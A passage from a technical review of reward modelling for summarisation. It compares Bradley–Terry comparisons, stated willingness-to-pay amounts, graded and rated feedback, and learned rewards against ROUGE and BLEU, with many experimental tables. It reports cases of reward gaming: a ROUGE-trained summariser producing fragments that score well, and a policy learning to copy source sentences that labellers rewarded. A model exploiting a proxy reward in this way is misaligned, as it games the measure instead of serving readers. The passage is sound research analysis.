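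Whitfill and Slocum's proof works this way with just two texts. With the third article in the example, a method that counts wins picks B, even for a developer who cares ten times as much about the dose.

They also work out exactly what the data would need to contain. Under standard axioms of rational choice, a developer's preferences between models amount to adding up expected rewards over all texts. Two rewards imply the same preferences only if

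$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x),$$

where $a$ is positive and the same for every text. The constant $b(x)$ is the level that comparisons leave open, and it can differ between texts without harm. The unit $a$ can't. Doubling the reward on medical articles alone would leave every choice within a text unchanged, but could change which summariser is best.

This matters only if a policy can't write the best summary of every text and has to trade quality on some texts for quality on others. In practice, the KL penalty limits how far a policy can move from its starting model, and all texts share the same network weights. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while they trained a chat model on comparisons. By the end, the loss had fallen on average but risen on 27% of the examples. They read this as a sign of trade-offs between prompts, though ordinary overfitting can have the same effect.

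### Agreement is not importance

Defenders of the Bradley–Terry model reply that choice frequencies reveal how strong a preference is. If 99% of readers prefer the summary with the correct dose and 60% prefer the better style, the gaps in reward are $\log 99 = 4.6$ and $\log 1.5 = 0.4$. The correct dose then outweighs both improvements in style. The theorem assumes that people choose without noise, so it doesn't cover this case.

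Whitfill and Slocum answer that how often people prefer one text to another can badly misrepresent how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. If both figures are 99%, both reward gaps are 4.6, and correcting two spelling mistakes raises the reward more than correcting one piece of dangerous advice. The problem may be worse for summaries, because readers spot a spelling mistake at once but often miss a false number. If only 70% of them choose the summary with the right dose, its reward gap shrinks to 0.8.

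This is their best argument. They add that most datasets have only one comparison per pair, so the data don't show how often readers would choose one summary over the other. That is true of any single pair, but a reward model pools similar pairs, so it can still learn that readers choose one kind of summary more reliably than another.

Their third argument is that the strengths people report don't follow the logistic distribution that Bradley–Terry implies. This seems mistaken, because the model assumes logistic noise only in the judgement of a given pair. The distribution they plot mixes thousands of different pairs, and the model doesn't restrict how the true gaps vary from pair to pair.

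### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum used a method from economics to measure importance directly. Labellers saw two chatbot responses, chose the better one, and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The researchers collected over 25,000 such judgements. Labellers reported that choosing and stating an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

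Each amount $w$ then becomes the target for a difference between two rewards:

$$\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - w\big)^2.$$

When each text has two summaries, this loss is the same as the difference loss of Lee and colleagues, except that a stated amount replaces the difference between two ratings. The amounts are therefore scored comparisons rather than ratings of single responses.

Whitfill and Slocum don't think an ordinary rating scale would work instead, because nothing makes a four-point gap worth exactly four times as much as a one-point gap. Five dollars, however, are worth five times as much as one. Ratings of summaries have another problem. People usually rate a summary against the text it summarizes, so a wrong dose and a wrong football score could each lower an accuracy rating from 7 to 3. The ratings would show that the dose matters more only if the instructions asked raters to consider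 the consequences of an error.

In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could judge each model as a whole. The labeller first gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on the choices alone.

The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the labeller's overall verdict matched the amounts in 32 of these, matched the choices in 4, and was a tie in 12. So when the amounts changed the decision and the labeller preferred one model, the change was nearly always an improvement, but with three prompts the amounts seldom changed the decision. The same person supplied the amounts and the overall verdict, which may have made the two more consistent. The researchers had also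 piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

A larger-scale simulation gave the biggest gain. An existing reward model replaced the human rater and labelled pairs of chat responses with either the exact difference in reward or only the winner. A policy trained on the differences gained 50% more reward than one trained on the winners, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. People can't state differences that precisely, so this result is close to a best case.

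The last test used the human amounts to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a pair as the labeller did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

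The results fit the pattern the theory predicts. Training on amounts doesn't get more pairs right, but it does better on the pairs that labellers cared about and worse on style. The absolute scores are less convincing. Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly, so neither model had learned much, and both lost more than nine out of ten contests with GPT-4. The results also depend heavily on the strength of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.01$ the first row becomes 50.0% and 65.0%, and at $\beta = 0.25$ both figures are 34.0%, well below chance. The model trained on amounts is never behind in that row, but such large swings suggest the training runs were unstable.

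The labels have limits too. Only five people provided them, with one person labeling each training item, and they agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set. Nobody paid anything, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and paid amounts were broadly similar. One of their examples suggests that some of the data are faulty. It has one of the higher amounts, 6.34, and the worse response is just "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error rather than something a chatbot wrote.

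The theorem shows that choices within texts can mislead a developer, but not how often they do. The 83% in the first test suggests that these choices are usually enough when the models differ on a few prompts. The question is still open for summaries, because these experiments all used chat responses.

### Slightly better, much better

A more common way to record the strength of a preference is to let people grade their comparisons. Many datasets contain such grades, but developers often discard them. For Llama 3, annotators chose among four strengths of preference, but Meta then merged the top two and dropped the pairs given either of the lower two (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*).

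The margin in Llama 2 and the scaled loss of Wang and colleagues do use the grades, but their developers had to decide by hand how much "much better" should count. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate this from the data instead. They put the grades in order, from "the second is much better" to "the first is much better", and separate neighbouring grades by thresholds $\zeta_k$. The probability of grade $k$ or lower is

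$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma\big(\zeta_k - (r_1 - r_2)\big).$$

Suppose there are five grades, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the first summary scores one point higher than the second. The formula then predicts that an annotator will call the first summary much better 27% of the time, slightly better 35% and equal 20%, and will prefer the second 18% of the time. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model. With only two grades and a threshold at zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

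Graded comparisons can supply the common unit that plain ones lack, because all texts share the same thresholds. A "much better" indicates a large gap on any text. But this works only if annotators mean the same thing by "much better" on every text and grade by importance rather than confidence. Stiennon and colleagues' nine-point scale measured confidence. An annotator can be completely confident about a trivial difference, so those labels would not have solved the problem of the wrong dose.

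Liu and colleagues explicitly tie the grades to agreement. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the first response. The reward model then fits 0.75 as its target probability, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 3$, about 1.1. This gives "slightly better" a precise meaning, but it defines strength of preference by how often people would choose a response, so the objection about spelling mistakes and medical errors fully applies.

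Grades seem to help a reward model order responses. Liu and colleagues trained two small reward models on labels simulated with a large one. When the labels had five possible answers instead of two, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% to 81.0% for one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the other. The gain was under half a percentage point on held-out pairs from the training distribution. The simulated annotators were unbiased by design, which may not be true of human annotators.

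Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on human grades from HelpSteer2 and, separately, from its successor HelpSteer3. They tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another set of response pairs, which gave twelve results per method. Their best version averaged 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for the scaled loss, 69.1% for the margin loss and 66.8% for a loss with fixed target probabilities. It beat all three older methods in seven of the twelve results. Learning the thresholds therefore improves scores modestly and removes some settings that a developer would otherwise have to guess.

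The learned model predicts the grades only roughly. On 448 test pairs with seven possible grades, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. On validation data, the paper reports 55% and 85%. The researchers also trained reward models with the older losses and fitted thresholds afterwards. The best of these, trained with the margin loss, came within one grade only 49% of the time on the same test pairs.

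Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their model's errors, measured by how far the worse response outscores the better one, are 87% smaller than those of a model trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. This figure is hard to interpret because the two losses put rewards in different units and theirs includes a penalty that keeps the thresholds small. Their model's score gaps may therefore be smaller on correctly ranked pairs as well.

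### Rating first and comparing later

Ratings and comparisons can also support each other in one dataset. Wang and colleagues trained their best reward model on one and then the other. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, fit both at once with a model called SCoRa, which treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. If summaries $b$ and $c$ have scores $\theta_b$ and $\theta_c$, the probabilities of a comparison $u$ and of a rating $t$ of summary $a$ are

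$$p(u) \propto f(u)\,e^{u(\theta_b - \theta_c)}, \qquad p(t) \propto g(t)\,e^{t(\theta_a - \theta_0)}.$$

The threshold $\theta_0$ is the score of a summary that people would rate as neutral, and the model learns it along with the other scores. The functions $f$ and $g$ describe how answers are distributed when the two scores are equal. If the only answers are −1 and 1, and both are equally likely when the scores are equal, the first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap between scores doubled. If $g$ is a normal distribution, fitting the second formula means minimising squared errors. SCoRa therefore includes versions of both standard losses, and every comparison and every rating helps to estimate the same scores.

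A single threshold would suit summaries only if all raters had the same standard and all articles were equally easy to summarise. With strict raters or difficult articles, $\theta_0$ would have to vary, or the ratings would pull the scores in the wrong direction.

Having both kinds of data isn't automatically better. Fageot and colleagues simulated 100 items and spent a fixed budget on ratings, comparisons or an even mix. When they chose items at random and both kinds of judgement cost the same, all three did about equally well, with comparisons slightly ahead. The mix won only after they changed the setting in several ways:

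- Errors on the best items counted far more than errors on the rest.
- A few items were much better than the others.
- A comparison cost as much as three or eight ratings.
- The ratings came first and steered the comparisons towards items that looked good.

In one version of the simulation, in which the items also belonged to known groups, a weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with ratings or comparisons alone to over 0.9 with a mix. Any split that gave each kind at least a tenth of the budget worked about as well. But that budget was enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, which no summarisation project could afford. The simulation also favoured the mix because it used only ratings to guide the comparisons, although early comparisons could have done so too.

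In a later study, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) use an algorithm to determine when to switch. The task is to pick the best few items from a large pool, using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and pairwise choices. At each step, the algorithm estimates the loss from wrongly including or excluding each item, then requests the judgement that should reduce this loss most for its cost. It mostly requests ratings in the first half of the budget, then gradually shifts to comparisons, concentrating on items near the cut-off.

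In the simulations, ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, and the budget was enough for four ratings per item. With ratings alone, the final selection fell short of the true best by 1.3 to 16 times as much as with the full method, which mixes ratings and comparisons. Comparisons alone did about as well as the full method when each comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings. When each used as much as three, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the full method. Using half the budget for ratings and the rest for comparisons was up to 29% worse than the full method, but slightly better in two of 24 settings.

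The time a comparison takes is therefore crucial. For someone who has already read an article and two of its summaries, one comparison takes about as long as two ratings, and at that ratio ratings added little. Ratings are more worthwhile when people would otherwise spend time comparing two obviously bad summaries. Fageot and colleagues also note that rating a long text takes little extra effort once someone has read it, so a reader who is already making a comparison could easily add a rating.

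Both studies used simulated judges and aimed to score or select items from a fixed set. A reward model, however, has to score summaries that nobody has judged. Concentrating judgements on good summaries may still suit reward learning, since a reward mainly has to distinguish the best summaries from the rest, but neither study tested this.

### Single scores learned from pairs

Some newer methods are designed to produce rating-like scores without collecting any ratings. A language model reads one response, writes a critique and ends with a score. The training data contains only pairwise comparisons, so developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model when it scores the preferred response higher than the other.

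*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) has the model score each response in a pair several times. The model is rewarded for each score of the preferred response that is above the other response's average, and for each score of the other response that is below the preferred response's average. If the preferred summary gets 8, 7, 6 and 5 (average 6.5) and the other gets 7, 6, 5 and 4 (average 5.5), the model is rewarded for every score except the preferred summary's 5 and the other summary's 7. The model also writes its own criteria for each case before it scores.

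Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, stay closer to Bradley–Terry. They compare every score $s_i$ of the preferred response with each of the $G$ scores $t_j$ of the other, and the reward for $s_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \sigma(s_i - t_j).$$

In the same example, the judgement of 8 gets 0.89 and the judgement of 5 gets 0.40. The team trained on about 21,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3, after leaving out pairs with weak preferences and very long inputs.

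One advantage over a judge that compares two responses at a time is speed. Scoring 16 summaries of an article takes 16 judgements, while comparing all possible pairs takes 120. An ordinary reward model has the same advantage, so the better test is whether the new method beats one trained on the same pairs. Jian and colleagues ran this test with two sizes of Qwen3:

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry, 8B | PaTaRM, 8B | Bradley–Terry, 14B | PaTaRM, 14B |
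|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.3 | 84.3 | 89.9 | 87.2 |
| RM-Bench | 70.3 | 78.7 | 70.9 | 80.3 |

The ordinary reward model does better than PaTaRM on RewardBench but much worse on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model detects small errors and ignores differences in style. When each model picked the best of eight responses, PaTaRM's picks scored higher in 18 of 20 comparisons, though often by less than a point. The gains may come as much from PaTaRM's critiques and criteria, which the ordinary reward model lacked, as from its way of scoring.

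These scores are absolute only in a limited sense. The model scores one response at a time, but both training rewards depend on differences between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding two points to every score for one article would change neither reward. The meaning of a 7 therefore comes from the language model's earlier training and its instructions, and the comparisons do not correct it.

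*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to tie scores to absolute quality with a small amount of rating data. The model gives a probability to each score from 1 to 9, and training raises the probability that the preferred response gets the higher score. Some responses are also labelled bad, normal or good, and training pushes their scores towards 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9 respectively. Training can still use pairs without these labels.

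With the labels, the 32-billion-parameter version gave most of 100 clearly good responses a score of at least 7 and most of 100 clearly bad ones a score of at most 3. Its accuracy at ordering responses rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers blame the labels, which an AI produced and people lightly corrected. With more careful human labels for role-playing conversations, a smaller version improved from 68.1 to 70.2 on a combined score for ordering pairs and identifying good and bad responses. A few coarse ratings can thus make scores usable on their own, for instance to decide whether a summary is good enough to show, but poor ratings can make the ordering worse.

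## Do policies trained on learned rewards beat policies trained on ROUGE?

In the few direct tests, which were small, people preferred summaries from policies trained on a learned reward to summaries from policies trained on ROUGE. The larger experiments mostly compare a policy trained on human judgements with a summariser trained to imitate reference summaries, and that comparison doesn't show whether training on a learned reward works better than training on ROUGE.

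### Training on ROUGE alone

Paulus and colleagues trained one summariser in three ways: on references alone, on a ROUGE-L reward alone, and on a weighted sum of the two losses. For 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, five crowd workers then rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
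| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. One of them, about a racing driver who missed the start of a Grand Prix, begins with two good sentences and then breaks into fragments like "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Its ROUGE-1 is 50.0, against 41.6 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. The fragments still contain words from the reference, and ROUGE does not penalize unfinished sentences. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

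Readers rated the model trained on the combined loss highest on both scales, so ROUGE can be a useful reward if something else, here the supervised loss, keeps the language natural. The KL penalty serves a similar purpose in later work. However, the gains over the supervised model are only about 0.3 points, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. Neither scale measures accuracy, and the combined model's summary of the same article nonsensically describes the driver as someone's team-mate in "the 11 races in Bahrain".

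### Changing only the reward

The cleanest way to test a learned reward is to use the same summariser and change only the reward it maximises. Böhm and colleagues did this with ExtAbsRL, their abstractive summariser, in which only the component that picks sentences learns from the reward. They compared the original system, which trains this component to maximise ROUGE, with a version that trains it to maximise their best learned reward. They had trained that reward on ratings, but with the pairwise loss. Three people rated both systems' summaries of 20 articles, apparently on a scale from 1 to 3.

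| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating | Articles on which it got the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The policy trained on the learned reward won on 15 articles, lost on three and tied on two. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time, which fits the paper's p-value of 0.0057 for the average ratings. Neither figure accounts for the small number of raters. Steen and Markert's simulations showed that ordinary significance tests give far too many false positives when the same three people judge everything.

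Besides using different scoring functions, the two versions reward sentences differently. The original system rewards each new sentence for its ROUGE-L overlap with the corresponding reference sentence, and rewards the summary as a whole only at the last step. The new version scores the draft with and without the new sentence and uses the difference as the reward, so a sentence that repeats an earlier one may add nothing. Six of the original system's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the new version's. Some of that improvement could come from scoring whole drafts, and testing a version that scores them the same way with ROUGE would show how much.

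Length probably doesn't explain the result. Böhm and colleagues made the version trained on the learned reward stop once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference, because the original system's summaries were about that length. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long its summaries would be without this limit.

The second system, NeuralTD, copies sentences without rewriting them and trains a new policy for each article it summarises. Five people rated summaries of 30 articles from 1 to 3. NeuralTD averaged 2.52, while Refresh averaged 2.27 and the sentence picker of ExtAbsRL averaged 1.66, both of which maximise ROUGE. The ROUGE-1 scores are in the opposite order, with 39.6 for NeuralTD, 40.0 for Refresh and 41.5 for the ExtAbsRL sentence picker.

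This result is weaker evidence about rewards because the three systems use different algorithms. NeuralTD also received a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it chose. The researchers picked that value by reading summaries produced with different bonuses. Later studies found that people who judge news summaries tend to like the opening sentences very much, so the bonus may account for some of NeuralTD's lead. Repetition accounts for little of ExtAbsRL's low rating. Only four of its 30 summaries repeated a sentence. Those four had an average rating of 1.2, and leaving them out would raise ExtAbsRL's average from 1.66 to 1.73.

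### Labellers who reward copying

Ziegler and colleagues trained policies on labellers' choices among four summaries and had labellers from the same company judge the results. The table shows how often the policy trained with 60,000 labels won.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised summariser | 97% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| Policy that started from the supervised summariser | 80% | 74% |
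| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The policy's summaries nearly always beat human-written ones but lost to the first three sentences of the text, which is suspicious. The policy had learned to copy whole sentences, and did so 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised summariser. The labellers may also have used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since finding a sentence in the source is much faster than checking a paraphrase.

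The policy copied selectively. About 28% of its Reddit summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "so". The untrained language model also skipped such openings, so the policy may not have learned this from the reward.

The labellers mattered a great deal. In this study, they preferred a Reddit post's first three sentences to its reference summary 97% of the time. Copying did poorly on Reddit posts with the carefully trained labellers of Stiennon and colleagues, though that later study also used filtered posts and shorter summaries, which may explain part of the difference. Their larger policy didn't learn to copy either. About 46% of the word pairs in its summaries matched the post in order, slightly less than the 49% for the supervised model of the same size.

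### Beating the references

In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on a learned reward to the Reddit references 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times that size to the references only 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on a learned reward, the figure was about 70%.

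This shows that training on human comparisons improved on imitation, but the policy also used thousands of hours of labellers' time. A fairer baseline would have been trained on new reference summaries that people wrote in the same number of hours. Stiennon and colleagues say this would have been too expensive.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" didn't train a policy on ROUGE. It compared the rewards by sampling many summaries from the supervised model and keeping the one scored highest by either ROUGE or a reward model. Even at its best, selection by ROUGE gave summaries that labellers liked substantially less than those selected by a reward model.

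No summary can have a higher ROUGE score than the reference. A summariser that maximised ROUGE perfectly would therefore reproduce the references and win half of its comparisons with them. A learned reward doesn't have this limit, because a summary can score higher than the reference.

Reference summaries are a poor target for news articles. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference, and found that 13 references left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. This is probably because the references are news highlights, often written for readers who have already seen the headline. Training on ROUGE rewards a policy for guessing the added information, although a reader would call it made up.

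### Taking length into account

The policies of Stiennon and colleagues wrote longer summaries than the references, so some of their wins may have come from length. To estimate how many, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \alpha_A - \alpha_B + \gamma \log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B},$$

where $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ describe how good the two summarisers are, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero gives the predicted result for summaries of equal length. Suppose, for example, that a policy wins 70% of the time with summaries 25% longer than the references, and that $\gamma = 1$. Length then adds $\log 1.25 = 0.22$ to the log-odds, and removing it lowers the win rate to 65%.

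The actual correction was about that large. It lowered the win rate of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of the policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size. It's debatable whether all of this should count against the policy, because a longer summary can include more of the post, and the policy improved most on coverage.

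The researchers had trained the reward on comparisons, but they also had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policy beat the supervised model on all four scales. It got a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the reference summaries. These results help to address the concern, based on experiments by Bansal and colleagues, that a reward learned from comparisons may look good only when people evaluate by comparing.

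### From Reddit to news

Stiennon and colleagues then gave CNN/DailyMail articles to the policies they had trained on Reddit. They used ratings for this test because the summaries differed too much in length to compare easily.

| Summariser | Average length in characters | Overall quality, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Reward-trained on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
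| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summary | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy had no training on news, but its ratings came close to those of a model of the same size trained on news references, and its summaries were little more than half as long. Its ratings rose by 0.87 points for every 100 characters of length, so longer summaries might have scored higher. Extending that trend to the length of the references would predict a score of about 6.5, but that length is far outside the range the policy wrote.

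Learned rewards transferred well from Reddit to news, but on this dataset the policy still didn't beat an extract of the article's first three sentences, which got the highest score. Even after a statistical correction to the length of the references, the extract scored 5.68, slightly more than the references.

### Policies trained on ratings and on comparisons

There seems to be no study that trains summarisers on ratings and on comparisons of the same summaries and then asks readers which summariser is better. *SumRecom* (Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak, 2024) comes closest, describing an extractive summariser whose reward can come from pairwise choices or from point scores. The goal is to suit an individual user, not to find out which kind of label works better. Users compare concepts, such as "cancer treatment" and "cancer symptoms", because the researchers think repeatedly comparing whole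 summaries would be more work than reading the documents.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) included both kinds of learned reward, though with different data, in a test on long answers to questions and instructions, reported in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained two small Qwen2.5 chat models on each of four rewards. The first two, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, measure similarity to a reference answer. BERTScore compares encodings of the words instead of the words themselves. The team trained the third, PrefBERT, on ratings with the regression loss. The fourth is an existing reward model trained on comparisons. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5.

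| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 2.57 | 2.59 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| Reward learned from ratings | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Reward learned from comparisons | 3.79 | 3.99 |

Training on either learned reward improved the models, while training on either similarity metric made them worse. People also preferred answers from models trained on the reward learned from ratings to answers from models trained on the similarity metrics.

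The near-tie between ratings and comparisons doesn't show that the two kinds of label are equally good. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters, was trained on 19,000 ratings, and takes a reference answer as input along with the one it scores. The comparison-trained model is about 20 times larger, was trained on 80,000 comparisons, and uses no reference. Human evaluators also found that policies trained with the larger model tended to be long-winded, which may have inflated their GPT-4 scores.

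Li and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that many recent summarisation studies also use. It samples several outputs for one prompt and compares each reward with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Outputs with a positive $A_i$ become more probable. Rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give values of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

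Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to the rewards of all summaries of one text, so it doesn't matter that comparisons leave this constant undetermined. But dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale. If the four rewards were ten times as far apart because the article concerned a drug dose, the values of $A_i$ would be the same. Whitfill and Slocum collected stated amounts to show which texts matter more, and ordinary GRPO would discard that information.

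### When word overlap rivals a reward model

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that a word-overlap metric can work nearly as well as a learned reward for chat instructions. They used BLEU, which measures what share of an output's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference, and lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. An 80-word output with a 100-word reference has its score multiplied by $e^{1-100/80} = 0.78$. Padding usually lowers the share of matches, so BLEU also discourages outputs that are too long.

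They first tested how often BLEU picks the answer that users of a public chatbot site had preferred. With five references from strong language models, BLEU agreed with users 74.2% of the time. Two reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6% (the introduction gives 75.6% for the second), and always choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%. BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from a strong model could give over 72%, while one from a very small model gave 60.9%, which is lower than always choosing the longer answer.

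They then trained three language models on 5,000 difficult instructions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

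BLEU gave almost 90% of the improvement that the learned reward did for the larger Qwen model, and about 60% for the smaller one. With Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the learned reward, but plain imitation beat both. The random rewards rule out the possibility that any reward would have helped.

The human evaluation is less convincing. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour. The second annotator therefore preferred the learned-reward model's answer in 47.5% of pairs, and preferred the BLEU-trained model's answer less often than that if more than 5% of pairs were ties.

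Rewarding word overlap may have helped in *BLEUBERI* but done harm in the experiment by Li and colleagues because the references differed in quality. The rows for imitation show that imitating the references improved all three models in *BLEUBERI* but lowered the chat models of Li and colleagues by 0.6 and 1.0 points. Li and colleagues' references included old Reddit answers and the output of an early OpenAI model, which were probably worse than what the chat models could already write. If so, rewarding similarity to a reference helps only when the reference is better than the model's own output. The studies also used different metrics and training data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

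The CNN/DailyMail highlights and Reddit references were poor targets, and a good policy could write better summaries than the Reddit ones. Better references exist, though. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human-written summaries won 70% to 95% of comparisons with five current models. Nobody seems to have tested whether ROUGE or BLEU, computed against references of that quality, could rival a learned reward for summaries.

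### Rewards for summarisation today

Today's summarisers often start from general chat models, which changes what a reward needs to improve. *LLM-ReSum* notes that readers already preferred summaries GPT-3 wrote from a prompt to those of earlier fine-tuned systems, although GPT-3's had much lower ROUGE scores. Many recent rewards for summarisation come from language models and automatic checks instead of new human labels.

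*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) replaces the human labeller with a language model and trains on its detailed judgements of several aspects of quality. Training directly on the resulting preferences worked better than supervised training on the same feedback. The usual method averages the aspects with equal weights, which the paper lists as a limitation because it may not be the best way to combine them.

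Averaging a summary's scores can hide a serious weakness. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average as four scores of 0.75, although the first summary might be fluent, coherent and relevant but wrong. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards for consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency using hypervolume, which in its simplest form is the product of the scores. The products here are 0.22 and 0.32, so the balanced summary scores higher. The method had better overall scores than standard GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it performed about as well as GPT-4 while writing shorter summaries.

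Rubrics make the criteria explicit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the score of output $y$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. A rubric for the drug-recall article could give the correct dose a weight of 5, the manufacturer's name 2 and good style 1. A summary with the correct dose and clumsy prose that names the manufacturer then scores 7, while a well-written one with the wrong dose scores at most 3.

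In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model uses a reference answer to write a rubric for each prompt. The rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The experiments cover medicine and science, but the method would suit summaries because it takes content from a reference without rewarding its exact wording, though it would also carry over the reference's omissions.

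Other rewards target accuracy. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports that using a single consistency metric as the reward can make training unstable. Its method converts scores from several metrics into preferences between summaries, drops cases where the metrics strongly disagree, and trains on the rest without human labels. This removes many random errors but not those shared by all the metrics.

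A summary can also earn its reward by being useful for a later task. *SUMONE* (2026) applies this to the memory of AI agents, which need short records of long histories. Another model uses the summary to reconstruct hidden parts of the history, and a language-model judge scores each reconstruction for recall $r_i$ (how much of the original it recovers) and precision $p_i$ (how much of it the original supports). The summary $S$ receives

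$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}(r_i+p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

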